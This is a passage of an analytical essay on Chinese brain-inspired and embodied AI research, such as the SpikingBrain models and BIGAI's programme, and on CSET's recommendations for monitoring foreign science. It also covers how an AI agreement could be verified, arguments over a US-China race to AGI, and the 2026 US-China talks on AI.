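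Pulse coding converts the values that pass through the network into whole numbers of pulses. The model divides the average size of those values by 3 to set a threshold, then divides each value by the threshold and rounds the result. If the average is 0.6, the threshold is 0.2, and a value of 0.8 becomes four pulses. A specialized chip could save energy by adding a weight whenever a pulse arrived, instead of multiplying, and by staying idle the rest of the time. On ordinary chips no pulses fire, and the model calculates with the number four.

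These neurons keep little of Li's original idea. Pan and colleagues removed the gradual leak of charge found in standard spiking models and reduced time to a single step for training, because the fuller dynamics made training complex and unstable. Xu and Pu had also hoped that biological learning rules might improve or replace backpropagation, the standard way to train a network, but SpikingBrain is still trained conventionally.

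Pan, Zhuang and colleagues converted a newer model, Qwen3-4B, in *SpikingBrain2.0* (April 2026). They kept compressed memory in 26 of the 36 layers, let nine others look up selected blocks of the exact text, and gave the last one full attention. The table compares each version with the Qwen model it was converted from. Speed means the time before the first word of an answer, and MMLU is a broad test of knowledge.

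| | Version 1.0 (7B) | Version 2.0 (5B) |
|---|---|---|
| Further training before fine-tuning | 150 billion tokens | 14 billion tokens |
| Speed, measured | 26.5 times faster at 1 million tokens | 10.1 times faster at 4 million tokens |
| Speed, extrapolated | Over 100 times faster at 4 million tokens | None |
| Savings, calculated | 97.7% less energy than 16-bit arithmetic, 85.2% less than 8-bit | None |
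| Savings, simulated | None | 46.5–48.1% less power than an 8-bit circuit |
| MMLU score | 65.8, against 74.2 for Qwen | 69.0, against 73.1 for Qwen |

The speed gains on very long texts did not come from pulse coding. When Pan and colleagues tested each component separately, mixed attention cut the wait at 128,000 tokens from 12.6 seconds to 4.7, while pulse coding made no difference on ordinary chips. The gains are smaller for shorter texts. In one common setup at 128,000 tokens, version 2.0 began its answer after 3.1 seconds, compared with 5.0 for Qwen, but then took longer to produce each token. Its clearest advantage was in memory. On eight chips, it handled 10 million tokens, while Qwen ran out of memory at 4 million.

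The energy savings are still theoretical. For version 1.0, the team multiplied the average number of pulses by a published figure for the energy of one addition. The calculation left out the energy needed to control the chip and assumed the chip could skip fetching data for silent channels. For version 2.0, the team simulated a circuit with real inputs from the network, and the saving over 8-bit arithmetic was about 50 percent instead of 85 percent. The simulation measured power, which is energy per second, so the energy saved also depends on how long each circuit takes to finish.

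Neither version of SpikingBrain is more capable overall than the model it came from. Version 2.0 averaged 66.3 on eight tests, against 69.6 for Qwen3-4B. The gap was much wider on AIME 2024, a hard mathematics competition. Pan and colleagues report 33.3 percent for the reasoning version and 46.7 percent after further training, while Qwen's reasoning model scored 76.7 percent. The team blames a shortage of hard training problems, which may be right. SpikingBrain is evidence that ideas loosely based on the brain can make a language model more efficient on long texts, but not that they make it more general.

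Chinese engineers are also using brain-inspired chips to run language models. In September 2026, a group including China Mobile's cloud company, Tsinghua and Peking University presented a system that pairs such chips with Chinese GPUs. IT之家's *国内首个国产 GPU + 类脑芯片大模型异构混合推理系统发布，较同类国产 GPU 算力集群性价比提升一倍以上* (2026) reported that the system delivered more than twice as much performance for the money as comparable Chinese GPU clusters. The comparison leaves out Nvidia's chips, which are harder to beat.

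### BIGAI and the turn to robots

BIGAI's programme departs further from language models. According to CSET, Zhu thinks a general system must handle tasks nobody defined in advance, set its own tasks and act on values instead of merely learning from data. Zhu's proposed test of general AI covers vision, language, cognition, movement and learning, as well as adherence to values ranging from "elementary self-value" to "group value".

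The published papers address separate parts of this problem. Zhu co-wrote a 2024 paper in *Science Advances* on learning concepts from a few examples at a human level. Results of this kind would help the case for imitation, but this one concerns a single skill. Other papers on CSET's list present a dialogue dataset or criticize how language models reason. CSET gives no scores for a complete system on Zhu's test, so the case for BIGAI's approach still rests more on its aims than on its results.

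Embodied AI has attracted much broader support, including a mention in the 15th Five-Year Plan. Hannas and colleagues say that, in theory, a robot that learns from its surroundings has a nearly unlimited supply of data, meets real-world constraints that should discourage hallucination, and can share what it learns with other robots. They offer no measurements of these advantages.

In February 2025 the city of Beijing set out to develop more than 100 key technologies, deploy about 10,000 embodied robots and build an industry worth 100 billion yuan ($13.8 billion) by 2027. A guide from China's National Library of Standards grades embodied systems in stages, ending with AGI.

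Chinese research centres also have working products. One in Shanghai has a simulator that can train 100 kinds of robot with a single codebase, and one in Ningbo has a humanoid robot that is precise to 0.1 millimetres. These are useful engineering results, but a robot's precision isn't a measure of general intelligence. Hannas and colleagues concede that embodiment "will not lead automatically to AGI", and that it's hard to tell how well skills learned in simulation carry over to the real world.

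Embodied AI is also not necessarily an alternative to language models. Pu suggests that a language model can serve as a robot's brain, and in 2023 the industry ministry called for humanoid robots with "brains" based on large models. One Shenzhen company lets buyers of its humanoid robot choose which company's language model runs it. If robots lead to AGI, language models may well have supplied much of their intelligence.

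### How much money goes to other routes

Hannas told The Washington Times (2025) that 30 to 40 percent of the Chinese government's spending on AGI may go to alternatives to large language models. He based the estimate on the number of funding items in government documents for 2024 and 2025, and said nobody knows the actual amounts.

Counting items could be badly misleading, because a computing cluster costs far more than a typical research grant. If four of every ten items went to alternative routes, but the average language-model item were ten times as large, the alternatives would receive about 6 percent of the money. The estimate also leaves out private spending, which funds much of the work on language models. The routes also overlap. SpikingBrain has state funding as a brain-inspired project, yet both versions began as Alibaba's language models.

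## What the report implies for competition and safety

The last pages of CSET's 2023 study discuss American policy, and their argument applies whichever route leads to AGI. Other countries want AGI because they expect an advantage from getting there first, so a country that restricts its own research falls behind without stopping anyone else. An agreement to hold back together would solve that problem, but only if each side could check that the other was complying. In its summary of the study, CSET calls agreements based on trust "sterile" without open access to scientific literature.

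The first step of the argument is the weakest. The "first-mover advantage" in China's 2017 plan did not refer specifically to AGI, and the size of any such advantage is in doubt. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, argues in *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) that building AGI first would not automatically bring dominance, because a country would still have to turn it into wealth, power or influence at a reasonable cost. If the advantage is smaller than CSET assumes, restraint by one country alone is less dangerous. Governments would still want the information, because fear of losing can drive policy even when it is exaggerated.

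### The five recommendations

Collecting and sorting 850 papers largely by hand took more labour than a small team could sustain, so CSET's first recommendation is to automate part of the work and find an institution to sponsor it.

The report also recommends a permanent body of professional analysts to follow foreign science through open sources, involving the federal government, universities and policy institutes. The body would cover every breakthrough technology, not only Chinese AI. CSET points out that China already runs the world's most comprehensive system of this kind and considers open sources its most productive.

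The third recommendation is to maintain contact with Chinese scientists. Most of those active in the field have worked abroad or will, and CSET sees these ties as a basis for outreach on shared concerns such as AI safety. It wants the ties "captured, characterized, prioritized, and encouraged", but it is hard to both catalog and encourage them. A list of Chinese scientists' foreign connections would be as useful to counter-intelligence officers as to organizers of safety workshops, and scientists who suspected the list had an intelligence use might drop the connections.

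Fourth, CSET asks both countries to keep their research visible to each other, except where national defence requires secrecy. Open publication lets other scientists catch poor or fake work, and foreign partners expect it in return for their cooperation. CSET adds that a country unable to follow a rival's research through journals will spy on it instead, which makes science even more secretive.

In its last recommendation, CSET warns against unilateral restrictions on AGI, agreements that nobody can verify, and ethical rules that only one side follows. Its example is the spring of 2023, when AI experts, mostly American and European, called for a moratorium while the Politburo called for developing *tongyong rengong zhineng*. If the Politburo used the term to mean versatile chatbots, it was not pressing ahead with what the experts feared. No government adopted the moratorium either, so the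 example only illustrates how one-sided restraint might go wrong.

### The missile gap

CSET cites the "missile gap", in a single sentence, as its example of the harm poor information can do. After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957, many American officials and politicians believed the Soviets would soon have far more long-range missiles than the United States. Some intelligence estimates projected hundreds within a few years, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960. In 1961 satellite photographs showed the Soviet Union had only a handful and the United States was ahead. By then the fear had helped justify an American build-up, which gave Soviet leaders a reason to build more missiles.

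The history supports CSET's general point but not its faith in open sources. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had boasted in public about missile production, so open sources made American estimates worse, and it took a spy satellite to correct them. Countries may need good information to hold back, but it doesn't ensure that they will. Even after the correction, the United States went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles during the 1960s.

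A similar mistake about AI could have faster consequences. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, discuss "mutually assured AI malfunction", a proposal for states to deter one another from building superintelligence by threatening to sabotage the project or, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. They warn that a government might wrongly conclude that a rival was training its most advanced system at a particular site, perhaps because the rival had begun to hide its work, and fire missiles at the site.

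### What publications can verify

Scientific papers show who works on a subject, where, and often who funds the work. They can also reveal a change of direction. In December 2025, Hannas and colleagues counted Chinese papers on embodied AI by quarter and found that the number rose continuously from the spring of 2023 and spiked two years later.

An agreement to limit AI would require information that is mostly missing from published papers, such as how much computing power each country uses for training and what its unreleased models can do. Companies train many of the strongest models and don't have to publish their methods, and researchers choose which results to report. Papers also appear some time after the work is done.

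The deeper problem is that publication is voluntary. A country that broke an agreement would simply keep the work out of its journals.

A gap in published research can reveal secret work. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped printing work on nuclear fission, and he warned Stalin that the Americans were probably building a bomb. A standing team of analysts could watch for similar gaps in AI research. But Flyorov couldn't tell from the gap how far the Americans had got, and AI companies may stop publishing simply to avoid helping their competitors.

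Open sources are better suited to early warning than to checking compliance with an agreement. *Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025) cites the surprise over DeepSeek's success as proof that the United States and its allies lacked a reliable system for tracking Chinese AI. DeepSeek had been releasing models and technical reports for more than a year before it became famous in January 2025, so closer reading might well have prevented the surprise. This example strongly supports CSET's case for a monitoring body, but DeepSeek wasn't hiding its work, whereas a country breaking an agreement would be.

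Verifying computing power is more promising. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect that frontier AI may continue to need large clusters of chips, which are relatively easy to monitor. Satellites can photograph big data centres, and records of chip sales and electricity use give a rough idea of their size. None of this shows what the chips are computing, so an agreement would probably also need inspections and tests of the trained models. Outsiders can already test the many Chinese models that are free to download, but they would need the developer's cooperation to test the rest.

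Inspections could expose commercial or military secrets, which gives both sides a reason to refuse them. Better algorithms are a longer-term problem because they let developers reach the same ability with fewer chips. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, expect that developers will eventually be able to build superintelligence on widely available hardware, which would make any limit based on large clusters ineffective. They add that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that tests of its abilities are imprecise.

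Verification also achieves little unless violations have consequences. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest severe economic sanctions as a starting point but admit there are few concrete proposals.

There is little sign that the United States has built the monitoring body that CSET proposed. In January 2023, before the report came out, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit was looking for better ways to track foreign science through open sources, but that is much less than a permanent staff. In December 2025 Hannas and colleagues were still asking for "a broad monitoring effort" and wrote that a few analysts who could read Chinese gave only "a fractional view". In August 2026 CNAS urged the United States to develop a way to track the inputs to AGI and the performance of frontier systems. Both groups would have little reason to ask if a public programme were already doing this work, although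 a secret one may exist.

### Whether talk of a race creates one

Some critics think the greater danger comes from describing China as a competitor for AGI. Ó hÉigeartaigh, who doubts that China is racing, calls the story of a race to superintelligence "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted in Rendall et al.). Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum explain how such a story could come true. A country that races may convince its rival that racing is the only protection against domination. The rival may also wrongly conclude that the two sides could never agree to hold back.

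The dispute is modeled as a game between two countries. The numbers show how good each outcome is for a country, and only their order matters.

| Outcome | As supporters of racing see it | As Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum see it |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 each | 5 each |
| Only one races | 4 for the racer, 0 for the other | 3 for the racer, 0 for the other |
| Both race | 2 each | 1 each |

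Supporters of racing think a country does better by racing whatever its rival does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum assign a lower value to racing, because it raises the risk of catastrophe and may not bring domination, and a higher value to both countries holding back, because cooperation reduces that risk. A country then does best by holding back if its rival does too. With these numbers, holding back is the better choice when the rival has more than a one in three chance of doing the same.

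CSET's proposals make more sense in the second game, where each country would rather hold back if the other does too. Evidence that the other is holding back may then be enough to prevent a race, whereas information alone won't stop countries that gain by cheating. But this reliance on evidence also makes false alarms dangerous, because a study that overstates China's ambitions could lead the United States to race when it would otherwise have held back.

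Companies and officials also use talk of a race with China to argue against safety rules. OpenAI has argued that certain rules, such as those on copyrighted material, would hurt the United States in that race. The Trump administration has promised to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers" for the same reason. Rendall and colleagues warn that a race could end with the rival winning, a war, or humans losing control of AI. They think a race would also leave less time for safety research and make it harder for American and Chinese scientists to collaborate on it.

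Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* includes CSET among the organizations that appear to have shaped the Biden administration's thinking about the race. The claim is about CSET as an institution, not the 2023 study, whose recommendations don't mention the chip export controls that became central to American policy.

"China's Cognitive AI Research" contains possible answers to much of this criticism. It calls "an unrestrained race to the top" risky, favours outreach on safety, and warns that secrecy could set off a cycle of measures and countermeasures. Its authors could add that better information, which the report calls for, is the remedy for exaggerated fears.

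That defence is weaker for their later writing. In May 2025 Hannas and colleagues wrote that DeepSeek's rise confirmed that China and the United States were "in a race to build artificial general intelligence". Their only evidence was that DeepSeek, other Chinese organizations and the government shared the goal. By December 2025 Hannas and colleagues had become more critical of race talk, complaining that people who argue for a race usually equate winning with spending ever more on large models.

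In October 2026, after years of American talk about a race, Rendall and colleagues still saw no clear sign that China had joined one. The critics' idea that such talk causes races is therefore plausible, but no one has observed the effect.

### Alternative routes and built-in values

CSET later recommended that the United States do more than monitor China's research. In January 2025 it called for government support for alternatives to large language models, warning that Western developers were relying on a "monoculture" and might have little to fall back on if it failed. This is reasonable as insurance, even though language models have improved greatly since then. But it could also make an agreement on AGI harder to verify. The agreement would have to cover each new route, and a route that needed less computing power, as supporters of brain-inspired AI hope theirs will, would be harder to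 detect.

CSET has also reported on Chinese research on building values into AI. According to CSET, the state sponsors this work to guide how AI learns on its own, make it safe, and ensure that it reflects the needs of the people and the state.

The most ambitious example is a "large-scale social simulator" in Wuhan, which had reached version 1.0 by October 2024. An institute led by Peking University is building it, with BIGAI's Zhu Songchun as chief scientist. A BIGAI scientist described a virtual society of millions of people that predicts the long-term effects of policy decisions. The simulator draws on data about individuals, groups and public services, and Zhu lists monitoring how people move around large cities among its uses. Hannas and colleagues argue that the built-in values are meant to keep what the AI learns and produces in line with the Communist Party's needs. They find it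 hard to imagine an outcome consistent with Western freedom of choice and expression.

Hannas and colleagues' concern about surveillance is well founded, since the developers describe the simulator as a tool of "social governance". The report doesn't establish how well the simulator works, because it relies on the developers' descriptions and includes no independent tests. Hannas and colleagues also see a hint of its future use in a Tsinghua University simulation of how inflammatory messages spread, but social scientists in many countries study that question.

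Choosing an AI's values is a separate problem from making it follow them reliably. China and the United States will disagree about the values, but both face the same technical problem of reliability. Rendall and colleagues argue that no country gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligence, so each has a reason to share its solutions. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, which hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. CSET's warning about unilateral safeguards therefore applies much less to safety research than to limits on what a country builds. Sharing is still risky, because a method that makes AI obey its operators would also make it more useful for surveillance.

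### Talks and proposed limits in 2026

The two governments have begun the kind of contact that CSET recommended, though between officials rather than scientists. In May 2026 Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Beijing and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks. They met in Washington that September and agreed on a dialogue about AI's risks and benefits and on a separate channel for AI incidents.

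The White House called the first of these the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". The name is misleading because Trump, who dislikes the term "artificial intelligence", uses "super intelligence" for all AI. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported that, according to the White House, both leaders had agreed on the new term. But the Chinese government still used "AI" in its announcement, as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The next exchange was due by the end of November, but it is unclear whether it took place.

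Neither arrangement limits what either country may build, and the incident channel works only if governments choose to use it. *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) described the summit as "short on breakthroughs". Still, a government could use the channel to ask about activity at a foreign data centre before acting on a mistaken reading of it.

CNAS finds that AGI is moving up Beijing's list of priorities but is not the guiding aim it is in Silicon Valley. It recommends putting AGI on the agenda of talks with China. It also recommends that the United States rehearse how it might stop China from developing AGI and prepare to steal the technology if China develops it first. CSET had warned in 2023 that such clandestine efforts would drive research underground, and Chinese officials who read CNAS's public advice would have good reason to hide more.

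CNAS also raises the possibility that nobody will be able to tell when a country reaches AGI, which would be a problem for any treaty that takes effect at that point. Limits on something measurable, such as computing power, would avoid this problem as long as advanced AI needs large clusters.

Some researchers want much stricter limits than the two governments have discussed. Rendall and colleagues cite proposals for international restrictions or a worldwide moratorium, including the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A*, from July 2026, and the philosopher William MacAskill's plan for a global convention. Other proposals would put advanced research under a single international body. The American Baruch Plan of 1946 would have done the same with atomic energy, but the Soviet Union rejected it, and Rendall and colleagues expect some of the same obstacles. They think joint safety research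 could succeed even if the stricter proposals fail, and they would begin by bringing Chinese experts into existing international forums. Neither country would have to verify that the other was holding back before starting joint research.
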